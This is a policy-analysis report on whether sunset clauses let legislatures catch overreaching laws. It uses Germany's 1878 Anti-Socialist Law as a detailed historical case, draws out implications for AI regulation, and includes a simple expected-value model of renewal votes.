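# Sunset clauses and renewal votes in AI law: what Germany's Anti-Socialist Law of 1878 to 1890 shows about checking overreach

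## The 1878 law, expiry clauses and what counts as overreach

A sunset clause, or expiry clause, ends a law or part of it on a fixed date unless the legislature acts. Parliaments have attached such clauses mainly to laws passed in a hurry or under protest, such as anti-terrorism powers and pandemic restrictions. Some lawmakers now write them into restrictions on artificial intelligence because nobody can be confident of drafting a good rule for a technology that changes every few months. The legislature passes an imperfect rule and undertakes to vote on it again in a few years. This report examines the open question of whether legislators catch the excesses of the first vote when they hold the second.

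Germany's Anti-Socialist Law of 1878 banned the Social Democrats' organisations, meetings and press, and it had an expiry date from the start. The Reichstag, the German Empire's elected parliament, renewed it four times, then refused to do so again in January 1890. The law expired that September.

### Sunset clauses, review clauses and delayed starts

An ordinary law lasts until a later law repeals it, as Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) note in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, a study for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy. A law with a sunset clause expires unless a majority votes to keep it, so its supporters, rather than its opponents, have to find a majority. The vote to keep it is called a reauthorisation, or renewal. English statutes contained sunset clauses by 1500.

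A review clause is weaker than a sunset clause because it only creates a duty to report on a law or reconsider it, and the law stays in force whatever the review finds. In an agreement that the European Parliament summarises, the EU institutions undertake to consider review clauses systematically, and to use sunset clauses where a law should apply only for a fixed period. Legislatures often combine the two so that a report arrives before the renewal vote. Without a review, legislators must decide by the expiry date using whatever information the government chooses to give them, which was roughly the situation in Germany under the 1878 law.

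Some laws also start late. Ranchordás (2015), in *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy*, uses the term "sunrise clause" for a provision that takes effect only after a future date and once certain conditions hold. Similarly, many sections of a British Act have no effect until a minister makes a commencement order. Lord Norton, in his foreword to the study by Molloy and colleagues, cites the Easter Act 1928, which fixed a date for Easter but has never been brought into force. A delayed start gives people time to prepare, or ministers time to change their minds, but once the restriction begins it is as permanent as any other.

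### The Reichstag, the chancellor and the parties

The constitution of 1871 combined elected and monarchical government. According to Leipzig University's lecture chart *Die Verfassung des Deutschen Reichs vom 16. April 1871*, men over 25 who did not receive poor relief elected the Reichstag by equal and secret ballot. Laws needed the consent of both the Reichstag and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. The emperor appointed the chancellor, who answered to him, so a defeat in the Reichstag did not bring down the government. Otto von Bismarck was chancellor from 1871 until March 1890. With the Bundesrat's consent, the government could also dissolve the Reichstag early and call an election. After a failed attempt on the life of Emperor Wilhelm I, the government introduced a first anti-socialist bill, which the Reichstag rejected. A second attacker then wounded the emperor badly,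 and Bismarck blamed the Social Democrats for both attacks. The government dissolved the Reichstag in June 1878, and the voters returned a more conservative house.

These rules gave an expiry date more force than it might have elsewhere. The Reichstag could not have repealed a permanent law without the Bundesrat's agreement, but it could end an expiring one by refusing to renew it. It did so, however, under the threat of dissolution.

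Six parties matter for the votes:

- The Conservatives drew on landowners and the Protestant establishment, above all in Prussia.
- The Free Conservatives, who sat in the Reichstag as the German Reich Party, were a smaller group of landowners, industrialists and officials close to Bismarck.
- The National Liberals were the right wing of German liberalism and the party of much of the business and educated middle class.
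- The Progressives were left liberals and defenders of parliamentary rights; in 1884 they merged into the German Free-minded Party.
- The Centre represented political Catholicism and had lately been the target of Bismarck's campaign against the Catholic Church.
- The Social Democrats were the workers' party, which two older parties had formed in 1875 and which bore the name Socialist Workers' Party until 1890.

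In October 1878 the Conservatives, Free Conservatives and National Liberals passed the law against the other three. According to the Bundestag's account of the imperial parties, their blocs never lasted long enough to become stable governing coalitions. Each renewal therefore required someone to put together a new majority.

### What the law did

The full law has thirty sections, and the online collection German History in Documents and Images includes an English translation, *Anti-Socialist Law (October 21, 1878)*.

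Sections 1 to 8 dealt with associations. The police authority of each state had to ban any society that aimed to overthrow the political or social order "through social-democratic, socialistic, or communistic endeavors". It also had to ban any society in which such endeavours appeared in a way that endangered the public peace, "particularly" the harmony among the classes. A ban applied throughout the empire and covered any new society that was the old one under another name. The authorities then seized the banned society's money and property. Independent mutual-aid funds were treated more mildly at first. Officials could attend their meetings, read their books, replace their officers and take over their cash, and could ban a fund if the trouble continued.

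Sections 9 and 10 required the police to break up any meeting where efforts to overthrow the existing order appeared, and to forbid any meeting that the facts suggested would further them. Festivals and processions counted as meetings. Sections 11 to 15 applied to print. Once the police had banned a single issue of a newspaper, they could ban all its future issues. They could also seize a publication before it was banned, provided that the state authority banned it within a week of receiving the seized copies. Section 16 prohibited raising money for the cause.

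The law penalised a wide range of people. A member of a banned society risked a fine of up to 500 marks or up to three months in prison. Anyone who chaired the society, spoke for it, kept its accounts, sent out its invitations or lent it a room faced between one month and a year in prison. Distributing a banned publication carried a fine of up to 1,000 marks or up to six months in prison. Someone who broke a ban without knowing of it could still be fined up to 150 marks if the official gazette had announced it. Courts could allow the police to bar convicted professional agitators from particular towns, and could forbid convicted innkeepers, printers and booksellers who made a business of agitation to carry on their trade.

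The law offered one semi-independent check on these powers. Sections 26 and 27 set up a complaints commission of four members of the Bundesrat and five judges from the highest courts. Five members, at least three of them judges, could decide a case. The commission could hear sworn witnesses, and its rulings were final. Only a society that the police had banned or put under state control, or the publisher, editor or author of a banned publication, could appeal to it. They had a week to do so, and the ban or control applied in the meantime. Anyone contesting the breaking-up of a meeting, a ban on collections, an expulsion or the loss of a bookselling licence could complain only to the higher administrative authority over the officials who had acted.

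Section 28 contained the harshest powers, usually known as the minor state of siege. Where socialist agitation endangered public safety in a district, the state government could impose special rules there for up to a year, with the Bundesrat's consent. It could require police permission for every meeting, ban the distribution of publications in the street, control weapons, and exclude anyone "from whom danger to public safety and order is to be feared", even without a conviction. A Reichstag committee had proposed to bar expulsion from people's home towns, but the final law had no such exception, so the police could expel a worker from the city where his family lived. The government declared a minor state of siege in Berlin in November 1878 and expelled 67 people. In Hamburg, about 350 people were expelled from October 1880 onward.

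In return, the government had to account to the Reichstag for every such order at once, or as soon as it next met. The original text, in German History in Documents and Images' *Das Sozialistengesetz (21. Oktober 1878)*, uses the word *Rechenschaft*, which implies justification as well as notice. But nothing in the section allowed the deputies to cancel an order. Under the bill that the Reichstag rejected in May 1878, the Bundesrat would have had to lift a ban on a society or publication whenever the Reichstag demanded it. That bill would also have expired after three years. The October law had an expiry date too, but it gave the deputies no such veto over individual bans.

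The law did not affect the right to vote or to stand for election. Social Democrats could still run for the Reichstag as individuals, and those elected could speak there under parliamentary immunity. Even under a minor state of siege, meetings for an announced election needed no prior police permission. When the Reichstag first renewed the law, in 1880, it also made explicit that deputies staying at the seat of parliament during a session could not be expelled under it. Deputies received no pay until 1906, which put less wealthy candidates at a disadvantage, according to the Deutsches Historisches Museum's *Leipziger Strasse 4, Berlin*. Still, at every renewal some of the law's targets sat in the chamber and could describe what the police had been doing.

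### How long each term lasted

Section 30 kept the law in force until 31 March 1881. The government's draft of September 1878 had no end date, and the Reichstag added one as part of the bargain that got the law passed. Only the first term lasted about two and a half years, although accounts of the period often describe the law as coming up for renewal at that interval throughout.

| Reichstag vote | In force until | Length of term | Time until the next vote |
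|---|---|---|---|
| October 1878 | 31 March 1881 | about 2 years 5 months | 19 months |
| May 1880 | 30 September 1884 | 3 years 6 months | 4 years |
| May 1884 | 30 September 1886 | 2 years | 23 months |
| April 1886 | 30 September 1888 | 2 years | 22 months |
| February 1888 | 30 September 1890 | 2 years | 23 months |

The last column is arguably the one that matters for checking overreach. It differs from the length of the terms because the government always sought renewal months before the law expired. The first renewal came so early that the Reichstag that had passed the law voted on it again, with no election in between, and gave the government four years.

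### What enforcement amounted to

The usual totals for the law's enforcement come from August Bebel, who led the party and sat in the Reichstag. He presented them to the party's congress at Halle in October 1890, a few days after the law lapsed. By his count, the authorities had banned 155 periodicals and about 1,200 other publications, dissolved 332 workers' associations and expelled nearly 900 people, and the courts had convicted about 1,500.

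Bebel's figures are more likely to be somewhat low than inflated. He was not a neutral compiler, and his party had reason to exaggerate after twelve years of persecution, but his figures broadly agree with the other surviving reports, and contemporary tallies tended to come with warnings that they were incomplete. German History in Documents and Images also gives about 1,500 people sentenced to a total of more than 800 years in prison. That is a little over six months each, under a law whose ordinary maximum sentence was a year. Enforcement was harshest in the early years, so the long gap between votes, from 1880 to 1884, covered part of the period when another review would have been most useful.

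The total of 332 banned associations counts party branches together with choirs and sick funds. It is evidence of how severely the police enforced the law, but it is little help in judging how much of that enforcement went too far.

### Three senses of overreach

Here, a law overreaches if its text is broader than its stated aim, if officials apply it more broadly than its text or the assurances given for it allow, or if the legislature keeps it after the reason for it has ended. Even a supporter of the restriction ought to admit that these are faults. This definition is narrower than the ordinary sense of a law going too far. Many people would call a ban on a peaceful political party wrong however carefully it was drafted, but a renewal vote is no remedy for that if most of the legislature approves of the ban.

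The text of the 1878 law was broad. Its stated target was the overthrow of the existing order, but the second paragraph of section 1 also covered societies without that aim if socialist endeavours surfaced in them and threatened harmony among the classes. An unfriendly official could probably describe almost any wage dispute in those terms. Deputies could already read this paragraph when they first voted, so a renewal vote gave them another chance to narrow it but little new information about it.

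Wide application, by contrast, appears only in practice. German History in Documents and Images' *Folgen der Sozialistengesetze*, a commentary on an engraving of 1890, records that the police were still regularly breaking up socialist meetings that year, including peaceful ones. An officer attended each lawful gathering and could, if he chose, treat a remark against the monarchy or an explanation of Marx as incitement to class hatred. Section 9, however, allowed the police to dissolve a meeting only for endeavours to overthrow the existing order. The law mentioned class harmony in its sections on societies and print, but not in section 9. A commentary on a picture cannot show how often this happened, and the officers may also have relied on other laws. If this was common, the deputies could learn of it only from the people whose meetings had been broken up, because section 28 required reports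 only on decrees under the minor state of siege.

An expiry date most directly addresses the third sense, keeping a law too long, which is also the sense most open to dispute in the German case. Two attacks on Wilhelm I, in May and June 1878, were the occasion for the law. Neither attacker had acted for the party, which had expelled one of them shortly before. Wilhelm died in March 1888, and the law stayed in force for another two and a half years. If the attacks were the reason for the law, that reason had disappeared long before the law ended. Bismarck would have answered that the attacks were only the occasion and that the reason was the socialist movement, which was larger in 1890 than in 1878. On that reading, the reason never lapsed, and the law's failure to shrink the party became an argument for renewing it.

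## The case that an expiry date forces a second look

When the Reichstag debated the minor state of siege in October 1878, deputies of almost every party had misgivings about it. The government's spokesmen replied that the authorities would use it very rarely. The National Liberals defended the law's short term as a trial period during which parliament would keep control over how officials applied it. Eduard Lasker, who led the party's left wing, thought the legal guarantees too weak to prevent abuse and took comfort in the expiry date. Less than six weeks after the final vote, the government imposed the minor state of siege on Berlin.

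Supporters of the trial period could take this calmly. The deputies could now compare the government's promise of restraint with what it had done, and they had a set date to act on the difference, whereas under a permanent law they could only have complained.

### What legislators learn between the two votes

The argument is older than the German law. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, traces it to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. He expected the limit to make Congress debate the need for an army again at every renewal. He also expected the opposition to use each vote to alert the public, which would be useful even if nobody had learned anything new.

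Gersen argues more generally that a legislature deciding again after three years knows at least as much as it did the first time, and usually more, so on average it should choose better. The gain is largest when the first decision was quite likely to be wrong. When it was probably right, legislators learn little from a second vote, and opponents get another chance to end a sound law.

Gersen limits this argument to questions that have a correct answer once the facts are known. If deputies disagree because they want different things, three years of evidence will not bring them to agree. Evidence could change a deputy's mind about whether the police were breaking up peaceful meetings in 1880, but whether Germany should tolerate a socialist party at all was mostly not a question of fact. The learning argument therefore applies much better to how officials used the 1878 law than to the ban itself.

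Gersen also argues that expiry dates help when public fear drives lawmaking. People tend to judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, so they overestimate risks that are new, vivid or recent, and press politicians to act at once. Telling politicians to wait is unrealistic, and sometimes wrong, since the danger may be real. An expiring law lets them act immediately and leaves the long-term decision until the alarm has had time to fade. The Reichstag of 1878, which voted within five months of the second attack on the emperor, closely fits this pattern. But an expiry date does not itself calm anyone, and if a government can keep the fear alive or find a new one, the second vote may take place in much the same mood as the first.

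Some lawyers who write about technology recommend expiry dates for a different reason. In *The Innovation State*, Ranchordás (2015) proposes sunset clauses for disruptive innovations because rules about them quickly become obsolete. Where regulators do not know which rule would work, she prefers experimental regulations, which regulators try on a small scale for a set period and then evaluate. The small scale lets them compare places with the rule to places without it, which they cannot do when a sunset clause is attached to a nationwide law. Germany's minor state of siege did apply only in some districts, but the government chose those where it thought agitation was worst, so the deputies would have learned little from a simple comparison.

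One objection to expiry dates is that people need to know what the law will be. Ranchordas (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, answers that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society, and that citizens gain certainty in the long run.

### The argument applied to AI

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, apply this reasoning to AI. A statute creates compliance departments, business models and interest groups that depend on it, so it survives even if legislators drafted it badly. Their example is the computing-power threshold that bills such as California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act used to pick out the largest AI models. As developers use more computing power, a threshold meant for a handful of models comes to cover many, even if no one amends the law or applies it unfairly. They propose requiring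 a rule's supporters to show evidence before renewal that, for instance, an audit requirement had reduced risk.

In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, which he wrote alone, Frazier proposes that legislators set an evaluation period and criteria in advance, and that university centres for AI law could act as independent evaluators. He admits that practice has often fallen short. The political climate changes, an evaluation omits something critical, and the temporary law becomes permanent.

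Neither piece expresses much confidence that legislators will revise their laws. Dickinson and Frazier think elections reward visible action over patient revision. They would rather leave most AI harms to the courts and the existing law of negligence, product defects and defamation, and they recommend sunset clauses mainly for legislators who insist on passing statutes anyway. They favor expiry dates partly because they already believe most early AI laws will be bad, and that belief matters for the arithmetic below.

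### Who has to find the majority

An expiry date shifts the burden of winning a majority from a law's critics to its supporters, even if nobody has learned anything new. Suppose that 45 members of a 100-seat chamber support a law, 40 oppose it and 15 do not care enough to vote for either repeal or renewal. If the law is permanent, it stays in force because its critics cannot assemble the 51 votes needed for repeal. If it has an expiry date and opinion in the chamber is the same, it lapses unless its supporters win over six of the indifferent members.

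Gersen describes this as a difference in when each side must exert political effort. Blocking a repeal is almost always easier than passing a bill, so supporters of a permanent law can defend it easily once it is in force, while supporters of an expiring law must get it enacted again to keep it. The difference is greatest where several institutions can each block a repeal. Elbridge Gerry warned in the first US Congress that without an expiry date on an import duty, the president or a single chamber could keep it in force. The Bundesrat could likewise have blocked the repeal of a permanent Anti-Socialist Law.

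In practice, the burden of winning renewal may be lighter than it looks. Underhill and Ayres (2022) point out in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* that people who benefit from a new law or come to rely on it are likely to join the campaign to renew it. Officials whose jobs the law created also have a reason to support renewal. And shifting the burden to a law's supporters doesn't separate good laws from bad, because it is just as hard to assemble 51 votes for either.

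### Officials who expect a vote

Officials who want to keep their powers have a reason to use them carefully when a renewal vote is coming. Gersen argues that temporary laws strengthen Congress against the agencies, which must seek renewal and so have less room to drift from what legislators intended. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* argues similarly that regular expiry makes an American state legislature's veto credible and gives the legislature influence over what agencies do.

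Texas has a well-developed system of sunset review. A commission holds public hearings on each agency and recommends whether to continue, reform or abolish it, and the agency closes automatically if lawmakers do nothing. According to *There Goes the Sun* (2026), from the Knee Center at West Virginia University, the commission reviewed 13 state entities in 2024 and 2025, and the legislature adopted a substantial share of its recommendations. This is fair evidence that a well-staffed review leads to changes, but weaker evidence that an expiry date alone does, since most expiring laws have no standing commission to review them. Underhill and Ayres cite a 1990 survey in which twelve states had stopped their sunset reviews, for reasons that included cost, heavy lobbying and the failure to close many agencies.

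The effect on officials also depends on timing and information. The police of 1881 had little reason to worry about the next vote, which was three years away. Officials can also mislead the deputies by behaving well for the last few months before a vote and presenting those months as typical. The effect on officials is perhaps the weakest part of the case, but if it works, the public benefits during the first term, even if the legislature then renews the law without reading any evidence.

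### A worked example

Suppose a legislature passes a law that has a 0.6 probability of being well aimed, and so worth +10 a year, and a 0.4 probability of being overbroad, and so worth -10 a year. Nobody knows at the start which it is. The expected value is 6 - 4 = 2 a year, or 18 if the law stays in force for nine years.

Now add an expiry date after year three. The first three years are worth 6 whatever happens later. Over the remaining six years, a well-aimed law contributes 0.6 × 10 × 6 = 36 and an overbroad one costs 0.4 × 10 × 6 = 24. Two things can happen at the vote. The legislature may end an overbroad law, with a probability r, the catch rate. Or it may lose a well-aimed law that a majority wanted to keep, with a probability l, the accidental-lapse rate. The value over nine years is then:

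6 + 36(1 - l) - 24(1 - r)

This equals 18 + 24r - 36l, so the clause pays only if r exceeds 1.5 times l.

| Catch rate (r) | Accidental-lapse rate (l) | Value over nine years | Gain or loss against a permanent law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 16.8 | -1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 18.0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 21.6 | +3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 26.4 | +8.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 42.0 | +24.0 |

An expiry date can help even if the legislature is not very good at catching bad laws. If the legislature accidentally lets one good law in ten lapse, it has to catch slightly more than 15% of the overbroad ones for the clause to do more good than harm. But a clause that ends good and bad laws at the same rate does harm here, because more of the laws are good.

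The factor of 1.5 is the odds that the law is well aimed, 0.6 to 0.4, because the two kinds of law matter equally each year. At even odds, r only has to exceed l. If the law is 80% likely to be well aimed, r has to exceed four times l. I suspect that people who argue about whether to put an expiry date on a law are often arguing about these odds without stating them.

The date of the vote changes the size of the gain but not the 1.5. An earlier vote can prevent more years of a bad law, but legislators have less evidence to go on. With l at 0.1, a vote after one year with a catch rate of 0.2 gains 1.6, while a vote after three years with a catch rate of 0.4 gains 6. The Reichstag first renewed the Anti-Socialist Law after 19 months. By this reasoning, that was early for a trial of that size, unless the abuses were already plain.

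The most important omission from this calculation is that legislatures sometimes repeal permanent laws. If q is the probability that the legislature would have repealed an overbroad law after year three anyway, the permanent law is worth 18 + 24q, and the clause is better only if r exceeds q + 1.5l. The clause gets credit only for overbroad laws that would otherwise have stayed in force. Gersen notes that Hamilton never quite explained why a later legislature would fail to repeal a plainly bad law. In the German case, the Bundesrat's veto kept q close to zero, which makes the clause look better there than it would where a simple majority can repeal a law.

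The sum also assumes that the law would pass either way. Some laws pass only because they expire, and those should be compared with no law at all. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, studied a random sample of 1,025 bills from the US Congress of 2007 to 2009. About 13% of the bills with a sunset clause became law, against 5% of the permanent ones. Sponsors may add a sunset clause because a bill is in trouble, so the raw gap does not measure the clause's effect. Using a model that allowed for this, Fagan and Bilgel estimated that the clause raised a bill's chance of passing by about 60%. Suppose the clause brings in a law with the odds reversed, 0.4 well aimed and 0.6 overbroad. With l at 0.1, the catch rate now has to exceed about 0.57 before the country is better off than with no law.

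The case for a sunset clause is stronger if we also count renewal votes that narrow an overbroad law, since the calculation above only covers votes that end it. If every vote that caught an overbroad law turned it into a well-aimed one, r would only have to exceed 0.75 times l.

### What evidence would refute the view

Gersen argues that the benefits from learning cannot justify sunset clauses if legislators always extend temporary laws with little deliberation, or almost never extend them. He finds neither extreme in the American record, though his evidence is, as he says, anecdotal. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring despite extensive evidence that it hardly affected whom employers hired. It let a tax exclusion for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992, and it made extensive changes to the Superfund law on toxic waste when reauthorising it in 1986.

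Broader counts are mixed. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* describes most American sunset legislation of the late 1970s as rubber-stamped on expiry, while Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) found that most of the temporary laws he studied in Israel had expired. These findings don't settle the matter, because r concerns only overbroad laws. A legislature that renews a good agency without debate has made no mistake, and a temporary law that ends on schedule may never have been meant to last.

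The case for a second look would suffer more if renewal had little to do with how the law has worked. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* claims that renewal depends instead on the permanent policy that would apply if the temporary law lapsed, and on whether certain key legislators can accept that policy. If this is right, a deputy who found the ordinary law intolerable would renew the special law even after hearing that the police had applied it badly. Kysar (2011) likewise doubts that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information.

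It is hard to measure how often renewal votes catch overbroad laws, because the two sides disagree about which laws are overbroad. The best test cases are probably laws that a court, an official reviewer or the government's own figures had already shown to be excessive before the vote. If legislatures usually renewed such laws unchanged, or corrected permanent laws just as often, that would be strong evidence against the view. The Anti-Socialist Law supports the view only if deputies who had voted for it later changed their votes, or narrowed the text, because of how the police had used it. If changes came only from elections, threats of dissolution or bargains over other business, they would show that the expiry date gave the Reichstag power, but not that it created the trial period the National Liberals had promised.

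## The case that an expiry date gets harsh laws passed and then renewed

Lasker disliked the Anti-Socialist Law and doubted its safeguards, but he voted for it, partly because it would expire. Critics of sunset clauses think this happens often. They argue that legislators accept severe bills they would otherwise reject because they expect a second chance to stop them, and that this second chance turns out to be of little use.

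An expiry date does this kind of harm only when it helps a law pass, or makes it harsher, and later legislatures keep renewing that law. If the bill would have passed in the same form anyway, a pointless renewal vote just wastes some parliamentary time. A bad law lasts only one term if renewal votes work well.

### Berman's paradox

*The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (Berman, 2013) makes this case about American laws passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The best known is the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers within weeks of the attacks. Some members of Congress feared an overreaction, so as a compromise many of its provisions were set to expire within about four years. Berman argues that Congress expected such dates to bring a calmer reassessment, but they did not. Her paradox is that the legislators who worry most about civil liberties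 make things worse by insisting on a sunset clause, because it helps a severe bill to pass and the later votes leave the bill's mistakes in place. She advises them to stop treating expiry dates as an answer to their concerns. John Finn, a political scientist who studies constitutions in emergencies, had already raised similar doubts about sunset clauses in antiterrorism laws.

The argument assumes that laws passed in an emergency tend to be too harsh. The legal scholar Vermeule looked at antiterrorism statutes enacted within a year of a major attack, including the PATRIOT Act and Britain's Terrorism Act 2006, and he doubts that legislatures in that position systematically give the executive more power than they should. If he is right, an expiry date that helps such laws pass does no harm. That is harder to argue for the 1878 law, which punished a party for two attacks it had not organised.

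Evidence that expiry dates make people more willing to accept a law is limited. Fagan and Bilgel's estimate for Congress depends on a statistical model. Underhill and Ayres instead ran an experiment in which 1,639 American adults each read a proposed law, either on drug overdoses or on the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people with low incomes. They randomly varied whether the law leaned liberal, conservative or neither, and whether it had no expiry date, a fixed one, or one that depended on an evaluation.

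The expiry date did not raise support overall, but it did raise liberals' support for conservative laws. Liberals who read a conservative law with an expiry date also thought better of its sponsors' intentions and were more confident that a future Congress would change it if it failed. Conservatives did not increase their support for liberal laws, which is why Underhill and Ayres call the result a "sucker" effect. Their subjects were not legislators, and neither topic involved police powers, so the result doesn't apply directly to a parliament. But it does show some people opposing a law less because they trust a later legislature to fix it, and Berman thinks that trust is misplaced.

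### The bill of May 1878

Before the Anti-Socialist Law passed, the government had already failed to pass a bill with an expiry date, so the German case is not the perfect example it first appears to be. Pack's *Das parlamentarische Ringen um das Sozialistengesetz Bismarcks 1878-1890* (1961), a history of the law's passage through the Reichstag, covers both attempts in detail.

On 11 May 1878 Max Hödel attacked Emperor Wilhelm I in Berlin with a revolver so poor that Wilhelm did not at first think anyone had meant to shoot him. That evening Bismarck telegraphed to Berlin to suggest an immediate bill against the socialists or their press. Most of his ministers disliked the idea, and several wanted to amend the ordinary criminal law instead, but Bismarck insisted. Pack concludes that he expected the Reichstag to reject the bill and would be content if it did. The left wing of the National Liberals,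 the largest party, was an obstacle to his new tariffs and taxes, and if the party refused the bill he could tell voters that it had left the emperor unprotected.

Officials wrote the bill in a few days. It would have run for three years, after which the government hoped to manage without it. The deputies debated it on 23 and 24 May, and their objections had very little to do with how long it would last. Rudolf von Bennigsen, who led the National Liberals, said a ban on the "aims" of Social Democracy was too vague, since anyone might share some of them, such as better conditions for workers. He rejected a special law against one group and offered to help tighten the general law in the autumn. The Centre feared that the government would turn the bill on Catholics next. The Progressives said that the police could not defeat a set of ideas, and that driving the socialists underground would help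 them. Lasker thought the bill was too badly conceived for any amendment to fix.

The Reichstag rejected the government's bill by 251 votes to 57. It had already rejected, by 243 to 60, a very mild version proposed by Rudolf von Gneist, a jurist on the National Liberals' right wing, and the independent deputy Beseler. Their amendment defined the banned activities more tightly and set the law to expire six weeks after the Reichstag next met. The shorter term and narrower text together attracted only three more votes than the government's bill.

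The deputies' rejection of the May bill weakens the claim that an expiry date makes a harsh law easy to pass. They turned it down even though it included a veto over individual bans, a check missing from the law they accepted in October.

The May vote is an imperfect test, though, because the government made little effort to win it. Bismarck had not consulted the parties beforehand, and nobody had bargained over the three-year limit. Gneist was sincere, but his party had already agreed to vote the bill down, and only two other National Liberals supported his amendment. Still, the vote suggests that an expiry date does little to win over people who object to a law in principle. It can only help with those who could accept the law for a while.

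### The second attack and the election

Nine days after the vote, on 2 June, Karl Nobiling fired at the emperor from a window on the same avenue and wounded him in the face, arms and body. He then tried to kill himself and was in no state to answer questions. Bismarck's first words on hearing the news were that they would now dissolve the Reichstag. That night an official telegram announced that Nobiling had confessed to being a socialist, which Pack calls a deliberate falsehood. Newspapers close to the government also blamed the National Liberals for letting the socialists grow.

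The National Liberals gave way almost at once. On 6 June several deputies from their right wing declared the ordinary law was no longer enough, and the party's main newspaper announced that most of its deputies would accept special legislation. Most of Bismarck's ministers and the government of Baden thought the existing Reichstag would now pass such a law. Bismarck wanted an election anyway, while people were still angry. He overrode his ministers and the crown prince, and threatened to resign if Baden voted against him in the Bundesrat.

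The National Liberals changed their minds four days after the shooting, before anyone had negotiated the terms of a new bill, which matters for judging the expiry date's effect. In the October debate, Bennigsen attributed the change to the impression the attacks had made, the public mood and the need to reach agreement with the government.

The election of 30 July made it harder for them to turn back. The National Liberals fell from 127 seats to 97, while the two conservative parties together rose from 78 to 116. One National Liberal reported that in Württemberg only candidates who firmly promised to pass the law could hope to win. In Saarbrücken a delegation of voters told the sitting deputy that they would support him only if he made the same promise. Lasker's ally Franz von Stauffenberg lost in Munich, partly because he opposed a special law, and returned only through a by-election elsewhere.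 Many of the National Liberals who took their seats in September had therefore promised to vote for an anti-socialist law before seeing the bill.

### How the expiry date survived

The new bill had no end date until the committee examining it added one. The government first asked for a longer term, and then its newspapers called for removing the limit. In the full house, the two conservative parties proposed amendments that would largely have restored the government's text.

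Lasker had meanwhile lost most of his influence over the wording. On 1 October he asked the committee to put on record that the law covered only socialist endeavours aimed at overturning the state, if need be by force. That would have let Social Democrats keep criticising the existing order as long as they did not call for violence. Every other National Liberal on the committee voted against him.

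Lasker did better with the expiry date. He collected signatures from 20 to 30 deputies who pledged to reject the whole bill if it had no time limit. Bennigsen, who was negotiating with Bismarck behind Lasker's back, used the list to show that he could not deliver the party's votes without a limit. He also obtained a tighter definition in section 1 than the government wanted, and in exchange accepted changes to the minor state of siege.

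Bismarck was more willing to accept an expiry date than his newspapers suggested. In early October he told Robert Lucius, a Free Conservative deputy, that he would rather have a sharp law for a short time than a useless one for longer. He cared most about the minor state of siege and the power to expel agitators. He also saw the law as a first step and hoped to tighten it later, so he expected to return to the Reichstag whatever date the deputies chose.

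Emperor Wilhelm then wrote to Bismarck from Baden-Baden on 13 October, congratulating him on his firmness and forbidding any further concessions, above all on the time limit. The letter is not in the published collections of his correspondence, but Pack accepts it as genuine, partly because Christoph von Tiedemann, the aide who took its contents to Bennigsen that night, described it at length. It greatly strengthened the position of Bismarck, who had been close to accepting the committee's version and could now ask for more. Bennigsen used the letter to frighten his own left wing into concessions. To keep the expiry date, he reminded Bismarck of Lasker's list.

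On 17 October, Bennigsen, negotiating alone for the National Liberals, reached a settlement with three Conservatives and three Free Conservatives. The National Liberals kept the committee's expiry date and its clauses on the press. The two conservative parties got the emperor's right to appoint the chairman of the complaints commission, and largely what they wanted on expelling agitators. Days earlier, Bennigsen had rejected as unacceptable the Free Conservatives' version of the expulsion clause, which allowed people to be expelled from their own home towns.

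In the final debate, Lasker called the minor state of siege the law's harshest part, and hoped that before the law expired the Reichstag would improve the general law enough to make it unnecessary. He voted for the law but later voted against renewing it. The Reichstag passed it on 19 October by 221 votes to 149, and the liberal *Frankfurter Zeitung* wrote that Lasker had ceased to be a liberal politician.

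### What the National Liberals got for it

If the law had had no expiry date and Lasker's signatories had kept their word and voted no, the result would have depended on how many signatories there were and on the 27 deputies who missed the final vote. The parties that supported the law had won 218 seats, and 221 deputies voted for it, so almost all the absentees must have come from the other side. Many of them would presumably have turned up if the vote had looked close.

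| Signatories voting no | Result with the same attendance | Result if all 27 absentees had also voted no |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 201 to 169, passes | 201 to 196, passes |
| 25 | 196 to 174, passes | 196 to 201, fails |
| 30 | 191 to 179, passes | 191 to 206, fails |

The threat was real, but it would have sunk the bill only if nearly every opponent had come to Berlin and Lasker had kept at least 23 deputies on his side. He might not have kept that many, since only twelve National Liberals joined him against their party when the house voted on exempting election meetings from the ban. A defeat in October also might not have lasted, because Bismarck could have asked for another election. He threatened one that autumn, although Pack doubts that he meant it, since the crown prince was against it.

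Germany would probably have had an anti-socialist law by the end of 1878 even without an expiry date. The date made its passage smoother and kept the National Liberals from splitting over it, but the second attack and the election probably explain most of what critics attribute to the sunset clause. The government's behaviour fits this. It offered a three-year limit in May, when it expected to lose, and no limit in September, when it expected to win. If governments generally do this, bills with weak support will tend to have expiry dates, which is one reason it is hard to tell from a list of statutes whether the dates help bills to pass.

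The critics have a better argument about how harsh the law was. Bennigsen had limited bargaining power and used much of it on the expiry date, while he gave ground on expulsions, and hundreds of them followed. Bismarck said outright that he would accept a shorter law in exchange for a harsher one. An opponent who expects a severe law to lapse soon has less reason to fight over each clause, so a government that plans to ask for a renewal has good reason to let him expect that.

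The time limit was probably the one thing Lasker could get. His colleagues had just refused to narrow section 1 as he wanted, and only a dozen of them would break ranks over election meetings, while 20 to 30 would sign for a time limit. It is fairer to criticize the deputies who could have supported his wording but chose to rely on the expiry date.

### Why renewal might become routine

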